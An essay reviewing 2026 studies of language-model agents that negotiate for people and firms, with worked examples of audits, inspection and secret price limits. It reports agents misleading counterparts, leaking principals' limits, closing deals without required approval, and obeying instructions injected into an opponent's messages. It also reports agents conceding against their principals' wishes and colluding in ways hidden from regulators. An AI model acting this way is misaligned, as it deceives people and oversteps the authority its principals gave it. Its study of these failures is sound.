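Language-model agents nearly always reach a deal in experiments. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95.4 per cent of the possible gains, ignoring losses from delay.

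The agents were slow, however, taking about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for every round of delay, the agents kept 66 per cent of the gains, while equilibrium play would have kept 96 per cent. Liang and Xu treat this penalty as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes only seconds.

The weakest models also made mistakes that a principal would notice. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations, they accepted contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse them. The figure was zero for the strongest models.

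In Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen's *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models haggled over groceries and other cheap goods, and reached a deal at least 97.5 per cent of the time. When only one side knew both sides' price limits, that side got less than half of the gains. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, a buyer who didn't know the seller's limit got 70 per cent of the gains against a seller who knew both. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed agent opening with an ambitious price and the informed one moving towards it.

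The informed agents rarely told outright lies but often misled. In one case, a seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 offered its goods at $1.95 and called this a 1 per cent markup over cost. Training agents to earn more made them better at bargaining and less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained both sides together, total welfare was lower than with untrained agents.

The high rates of agreement don't contradict the theorem, because a deal was always possible in both experiments. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew the buyer's and seller's limits from ranges that never overlapped. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was at most $2.10 and the buyer's was at least $2.10, so $2.10 was always acceptable to both. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer knew the seller's cost, and trade was worthwhile whether demand was high or low. A harder test would include cases in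 which no acceptable price exists and the agents have to find this out. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) sets up such a game.

### Does the stronger model win?

Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually gets a larger share of the gains. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the smaller GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's strongest model got only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the strongest models of the other two companies, while Google's got 48 per cent.

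In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees for a week in December 2025, without asking them to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals were not carried out. In two of the four markets, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

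For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A principal with a weaker agent may therefore not know that it is losing money.

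Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in that trial. In a follow-up with books, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The main problem was that agents knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In all the theory so far, each player knows its own type, but an agent may have only a rough idea of its principal's.

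### Keeping the limit secret

An agent can reveal its principal's limit, the worst deal the principal would accept, even if it never agrees to anything worse. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, had 17 open-weight models negotiate refunds, medical bills, deposits and sales against a scripted opponent. Depending on the model, agents told the opponent their principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations and agreed to something worse than the limit in 1 to 26 per cent.

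Liu also measured how much an agent loses by such a disclosure. A careful rule-based agent captured 70 per cent of what was available above its limit. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the same agent captured nothing, because the opponent offered exactly that amount and would not change its offer. This is a worst case, since language models often fail to exploit a limit they know. Still, it shows why an agent should prove its limit only to a counterpart that has already committed to a fair response.

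Keeping a secret unstated isn't enough either, because an agent's offers can reveal it. Rani's *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that buys health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. A zero-knowledge proof, which can confirm a fact without revealing the data behind it, hides the budget from the insurer. But the agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking steps point to a limit near $3,000. Adding randomness to the offers made an observer's guesses 43 to 50 per cent less accurate, and 90.4 per cent of negotiations still succeeded.

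### A supplier and a customer

The value of a deal between two agents can depend heavily on what each side can check. Suppose that once a month, a customer's agent asks a supplier's agent to move a delivery. The change would save the customer an amount v and cost the supplier an amount c. Each amount is equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €12,000, and each firm knows only its own. If the firms made every change that saved more than it cost, together they would gain €2,000 a month on average.

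If the agents treat each month separately and can check nothing, they can achieve at most 84 per cent of the possible average gain, or about €1,690 a month. Suppose that one month the change is worth €6,000 to the customer (v) and would cost the supplier €4,000 (c). In the best equilibrium, the supplier's agent asks for €5,667 and the customer's agent bids €5,000. Because the bid is below the asking price, the change doesn't happen, and the two parties miss a joint gain of €2,000.

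Suppose an auditor can verify the supplier's costs. If the customer agrees to pay the audited cost of any change it orders, it will order a change exactly when v is above c, and the firms will gain the full €2,000 without anyone having to prove v. But the supplier only breaks even, so it has no reason to accept an audit. The customer could share the gains equally by paying a fixed €1,000 a month on top of the audited costs. It would have to commit to this fee for a longer period, since it would rather not pay in a month when moving the delivery is worth little to it.

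The supplier's records may also show its profit margins or its other customers' orders, which is a reason to disclose them conditionally. A simpler solution is to have an auditor report only the figure needed.

If only past conduct is visible, the firms can agree to name their true figures each month and split the difference. Each then gains €1,000 a month on average. But if the customer is honest, the supplier gains most by asking for €4,000 plus two-thirds of its cost. This raises the supplier's average gain to €1,333 a month and cuts the customer's to €444.

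A single high ask doesn't prove that a supplier is inflating its costs, but honest asks average €6,000 and inflated ones €8,000. If the customer's agent objects when the average over a year is above €7,000, it catches about 93 per cent of suppliers who inflate their costs in this way and wrongly accuses about 16 per cent of honest ones. Inflated asks earn the supplier an extra €4,000 a year, so deterring them requires a punishment of slightly more than five months without any changes, ignoring discounting.

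With more data, such as 36 months of asks, the same test would wrongly accuse only about 4 per cent of honest suppliers. Agents that revised deliveries every day would collect as much data in 36 days, so firms that rely on past conduct have a reason to let their agents negotiate often over small amounts.

An agent with a good record can still be unreliable. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared what 11 language models did in 24 games with the reasons the models wrote down. They warn that cooperative behaviour can go with opportunistic reasoning. The evidence is indirect, because it relies on written reasons, which another language model scored. But an agent that followed the exploiting strategy described earlier would at first build the same record as a reliable one.

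If each firm can inspect the other's agent, the customer can test the supplier's agent without waiting for a record, by running a copy of it with an invented cost of €4,000. An honest agent asks for €4,000, and one that follows the selfish policy asks for €6,667. The supplier can test the customer's agent the same way, using invented savings.

This test checks the agent but not what its principal tells it. A supplier could pass the inspection with an honest agent and then tell it that every change costs €9,000. To prevent this, the agent would have to take its costs directly from the supplier's booking system, and the inspection would have to cover that connection. Otherwise, the limit of 84 per cent for a single month still applies, however well the agents can read each other's code.

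### What exists today?

Firms already use parts of the audited version. Liang and Xu report that Walmart negotiates with thousands of suppliers through agents from the company Pactum. They list the usual safeguards for such systems, including databases for verifying costs, rules on which deals need approval, and human sign-off. These safeguards protect the firm that installs them but don't let the other side check what the agent will do.

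An inspection is useful only if the inspected agent is the one that later negotiates. The sealed processor environments described earlier can prove to outsiders which code is running. For a language model, the proof would also have to cover its instructions. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient both sides were, and these figures explained 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design produced in how agents divided the gains. A principal could therefore let the other side inspect a familiar model and then change the outcome with one line of its prompt. In *Project Deal*, participants did not even know which model was representing them.

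Enforcement is easiest when the principals make the commitment themselves. Two firms can write the audited-cost formula into an ordinary contract and rely on the courts. Commitments that agents make to each other are harder to enforce. Anthropic writes that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that trade on people's behalf don't exist yet. In its trial, the deals went through because colleagues had agreed in advance to honour them. A smart contract could hold a deposit, but it would need a trustworthy report of whether the lorry arrived. Without enforcement, there is little reason to trust an agent's promise, given that the agents in *When Agents Lie* broke about half of their announcements.

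Agents also need authority from their principals to disclose information or make concessions. Human agents already have legal duties of this kind, and Liu turned five of them into tests:

- **Loyalty** means never accepting terms worse than the principal's limit.
- **Obedience** means staying within the authority the principal has given, and asking before going beyond it.
- **Confidentiality** covers the limit, sensitive facts and weaknesses such as a deadline.
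- **Candour** rules out false claims.
- **Diligence** means pursuing the available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

In Liu's experiment, 48 per cent of agreements breached at least one of the first three duties. In 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, agents accepted a deal or shared a document without a required approval. When the principal raised its limit partway through, 13 per cent of later agreements met only the old limit. For one model, Liu added code that checked every binding step. This removed nearly all of the unauthorised agreements but did nothing to prevent leaks, because the code didn't check the messages. Liu tested only open-weight models, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

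Companies are still working out what an agent's mandate should look like. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. According to a *Financial Times* story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), the company has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment. If agents are to use the mechanisms described here, such a document would also have to state what the agent may prove about its user, to whom, and in return for which commitments.

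The last requirement is to limit what a simulation reveals. In the supplier case, the copy should contain the agent's policy but not the supplier's real costs. Even then, a customer that could run the copy thousands of times might learn how it makes concessions and exploit this in the real negotiation. To prevent this, the copy could run in a sealed environment that reports only whether it passed an agreed test. Hardware for this exists but has known weaknesses.

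An opponent can also attack an agent through ordinary messages, so a sealed environment does little to protect an agent that reveals its secrets when asked. In Liu's experiment, agents followed instructions hidden in the opponent's messages in 5 to 57 per cent of the negotiations that contained them. One agent gave away its principal's passport number and home address for a fake "compliance check".

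### Who loses when agents cooperate?

The mechanisms so far are meant to raise the players' total payoff. A principal may care only about its own share, and an agent that gives some of it away to raise the total may be disloyal. In *Project Swap*, according to 凤凰网, some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower, so that everyone would take one home. Agents told to be tough did slightly better for their own principals.

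Whether such a concession is a failure depends on what the principal wanted. One participant in *Project Deal* asked his agent to be nice because it would be dealing with his colleagues. A firm might accept a small loss this month to keep a good supplier. A trust limit suits these cases because it lets the principal set the most that its agent may give up in one negotiation. The agent shouldn't choose that limit.

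People outside the negotiation can't protect themselves in this way. Suppose two sellers can each supply a product at no extra cost, and a buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between €0 and €100. If the sellers compete, the price falls towards €0 and the buyer gains €50 on average. If their agents agree on a price of €50, the sellers together earn €25 on average and the buyer gains €12.50. The agents have solved their own social dilemma, but total welfare has fallen from €50 to €37.50.

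The theory applies equally to cooperation that harms outsiders. In *CoopEval*'s traveller's dilemma, for example, the contracts that helped the two sellers cooperate would raise prices for their customers. Private costs make it harder for a cartel to decide which member should make each sale, and Escobar and Toikka's test for honest reports would help it decide.

One response is to judge a commitment by who makes it. A binding formula between a supplier and its customer mostly affects those two firms, but one between two suppliers affects everyone who buys from them. Competition authorities could require firms to let them inspect any commitments the firms' agents make to competitors' agents. This would work only for commitments made through the agents. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes agents that run on the user's own device and keep an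 audit trail. It acknowledges that the parties could agree on a deal elsewhere and use the agents to produce a respectable record of it.

Privacy also conflicts with oversight. A sealed environment that hides a supplier's costs from its customer could also hide a price-fixing agreement from the authorities, and an agent that forgets a failed negotiation may delete evidence of price-fixing. The environment could keep a record of the agents' commitments for a regulator while deleting the private figures. With that record, a regulator could easily recognise a commitment to charge at least €50 as price-fixing, but would struggle to recognise it in two learned pricing policies that happen never to undercut each other.
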